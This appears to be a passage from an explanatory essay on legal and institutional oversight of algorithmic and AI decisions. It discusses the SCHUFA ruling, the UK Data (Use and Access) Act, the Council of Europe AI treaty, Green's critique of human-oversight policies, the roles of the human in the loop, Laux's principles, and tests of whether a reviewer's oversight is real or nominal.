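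The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, each company could have avoided Article 22 by saying the other was responsible.

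Under the judgment, the score's influence on the decision matters more than who signs the letter. That influence is hard to prove, because a bank whose decisions nearly always match the score may have reached them from the applicant's payslips.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a test of this kind. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations automate significant decisions in more situations than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if human involvement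 is meaningful, so an agency whose staff only glance at each case has a reason to describe their involvement that way.

The GDPR and the British Act both protect a person who is the subject of a decision, such as a tenant refused rent support. Neither would help with clause 14, because a vote on a bill is not a decision about any one tenant.

### Why legislatures make their own rules

Legislatures have traditionally kept outsiders from interfering in their proceedings. The US Constitution lets each chamber of Congress set its own rules, and England's Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. Legislatures still have good reason to protect their independence. If a regulator that answered to the government could switch off a parliament's drafting tool, it could hinder the opposition by doing so the evening before its amendments were due.

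A parliament that regulates itself can still be subject to outside law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to the petitions committee of the state parliament of Hesse, in Germany. A committee that used AI to sort tenants' petitions would therefore have to follow data protection law, even if no outside body could tell it how to debate them.

International law may add a general duty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to protect democratic institutions and the separation of powers from misuse of AI, and to provide adequate oversight, but leaves the methods mostly to them. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states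 of the Council. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which includes a signature from June 2026, gives no date on which the treaty took effect for the EU. Even once the treaty is in force, a parliament would still have to write the rule on what a member should do with an AI summary.

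A binding rule on MEPs' use of AI would probably require a change to the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which needs the votes of a majority of all members (361 of 720), not just of those present. The US House adopts its rules by simple majority at the start of each two-year Congress, so a rule on AI could disappear after the next election.

Wording such a rule would be as difficult as passing it. A parliament could not enforce "Members shall exercise independent judgement" without deciding what a member had been thinking. It can more easily check whether she kept a record of her choices or answered a colleague's questions about an amendment. It also has to choose a penalty, such as a reprimand or the loss of daily allowances, and apply it equally to both sides of the chamber. Courts may limit its power to impose penalties. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled those that the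 European Parliament had imposed on a Polish MEP, Janusz Korwin-Mikke, for remarks in debates. A rule about keeping records would interfere less with free speech than a rule about what members may say.

### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on arrests and reoffending with Chen, thinks that laws expect too much of overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm, can override it and do not rely on it too much.

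Green argues that all of these policies fail. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Discretion helps only if officials' overrides tend to improve decisions. But people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can introduce new errors and prejudices. Requirements for meaningful oversight depend on explanations and training to solve these problems, which they do not reliably do.

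His second criticism is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. A government can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official. In a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Eric Loomis objected that he could not examine how COMPAS, the commercial risk program, had calculated the score used at his sentencing. The court required written warnings about the program's limits but allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because judges could depart from them.

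The evidence supports Green's first criticism if the claim is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies require. Allegheny County's screeners noticed many faulty scores, and most people in the school board experiments went against the machine, so overseers can sometimes do the job. But lawmakers who require oversight everywhere cannot assume that every office has experienced staff and original records, as Allegheny's did. The second criticism, that human oversight legitimises bad systems, is harder to test because one would have to know which of those systems governments would have abandoned without it.

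Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If no such evidence exists, the agency should run experiments with people and the algorithm together. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

Testing whether officials catch the software's mistakes is much better than assuming that their signature makes a decision safer. For rent support, an agency could give its officials 500 old cases with known answers, including some that the software got wrong, and publish how many errors they corrected and how many they introduced. If the officials did worse than the software alone, the agency would have to redesign the review or explain what other purpose it served.

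A legislature would find the plan harder to follow. Its majority would be approving a tool that the opposition also has to use, so approval should need support from both. Suppliers replace their models, and results from the old model may not hold for the new one. Laux also warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. People readily agree that a system should avoid deaths and injuries, but they dispute what makes a decision fair, so no set of old cases could show that a committee had dealt with clause 14 correctly.

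### What is the person there to do?

Green's evidence is mostly about people correcting errors, which is only one reason to involve them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles. The three law professors disagree sharply about the merits of machines, but agree that regulators often add a person without deciding what the person is for. The examples in the table are invented.

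| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, counter bias or adapt advice to the situation | An attorney removes a reference to an Act that does not exist. |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | Clerks sort amendments by hand when the software breaks down. |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The member explains why tenants in arrears may appeal. |
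| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | An official meets a tenant before refusing him rent support. |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Voters can remove the member. |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has dealt with a concern, or represent human values | A parliament appoints an AI ethics officer. |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Nobody can file an amendment until the member has approved it. |
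| Warm body | Keep a human job | A reporter stays on after transcription becomes automatic. |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | A librarian explains search results to members. |

These roles need different people and different rules. An attorney who corrects drafts needs the power to block an amendment, but a librarian who helps members use a search tool does not. A member may be bad at spotting a wrong paragraph number and still be the only person who can justify the amendment to voters. Green's evidence therefore shows that a member's signature is a poor guarantee of accuracy, but not that her involvement is pointless.

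The roles of member and official do not excuse weak oversight. A member who has not understood an amendment cannot give honest reasons for it. An official who must answer for a result she had no means of changing is a scapegoat. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and argues that the law should take this into account when assigning responsibility.

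Article 14 is narrow compared with this list. The abilities it requires mostly serve to correct errors and stop a system that has failed. None involves giving reasons to the person affected, which is the part of democratic judgement a legislature most needs to protect.

Regulators often make the mistake of adding a human to offset an algorithm's weakness and expecting the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining the two creates new problems, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination does worse on average than the better of the two alone. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors.

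### Planning for overseers to fail

Laux starts from the same doubts as Green but wants to design institutions around them. Democracies hold regular elections and divide power between institutions because they don't assume that officials will be competent and honest. These protections make it easier for people to trust the government. Laux would treat the overseers of AI with the same distrust, since they may lack the necessary skills or have reasons to approve bad output.

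He separates people who can affect a decision before it is made from those who can only correct it later. The attorney who reviews a draft amendment is in the first group, and an auditor who checks the tool's logs a month later is in the second. A parliament needs both, because the auditor is less likely to be influenced by the deadline or the member's wishes but checks the logs only after the committee has voted.

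Laux proposes six principles for human oversight. Institutions should justify their oversight with evidence that overseers are competent. They should take some decisions collectively. Auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to win the next contract. Oversight bodies should have limited powers and check one another. People should be able to complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails. The public should be able to learn how overseers perform and whether they use AI themselves.

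The principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after two years takes with her what she has learned about the parliament's tools. Article 14 requires two people to check biometric matches. Laux thinks two are too few to gain much from combining their judgements and would add a third, but whether that helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 40% of wrong matches and rejects 4% of correct ones. If two reviewers must both agree to a match, they accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the wrong ones and reject about 8% of the correct ones. A majority vote among three such reviewers would accept about 35% of the wrong matches but reject fewer than 1% of the correct ones. Requiring two people to agree is therefore better when accepting a wrong match is much worse than missing a correct one.

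This arithmetic works only if the reviewers are independent. The assistant and the member both read the summary of the housing bill without comparing it with the bill itself, so the second review added almost nothing.

### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes a report on AI published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of British MPs and peers. The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but the government does not have to accept these recommendations. Crick, a government scientific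 adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available, and that people affected by the decision need a way to challenge it. A legislature can check for each of these five conditions.

Reviewers need information that does not come from the system they are reviewing. To check a summary of a bill, they need the bill itself. A parliament can test whether reviewers have what they need by removing a disputed clause from a practice summary and checking whether the reviewer could realistically have discovered the omission.

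Reviewers also need enough time to check the model's work. Reading a forty-page bill at two minutes a page takes 80 minutes. An office that allows 15 minutes to check a summary of the bill has effectively ruled out comparing it with the full text, even if office policy requires human review. A reviewer could still check three disputed clauses properly in that time, as long as someone other than the model chooses them.

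Authority means that a reviewer can reject the output and that the rejection stands. Written permission is not enough if reviewers have to explain only their rejections, as in the Home Office's immigration tool, or if a supervisor treats each rejection as a delay. The attorney's authority should cover the quality of the text, not the policy. If she thinks tenants in arrears should not be able to appeal, she can tell the member, who decides.

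A reviewer's independence depends partly on who employs them. The supplier's staff should not be the only people who judge its product, and a legislative assistant who wants an amendment finished by a deadline is badly placed to find reasons to delay it. Reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the machine's answer before noting what they expect it to cover.

The way people can challenge a decision has to suit the kind of decision it is. A tenant refused rent support needs to know that software was involved, get reasons specific to his case, and reach an official who can change the result. With a bill, other members have to bring the challenge, so any of them should be able to demand a full human check of a provision before the vote. Courts can step in later if the law violates basic rights, but not because a committee overlooked a clause. A tenant whose landlord looks through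 his payment records under clause 14 can't appeal against the summary that omitted the clause, so he has to find a member willing to propose repealing it.
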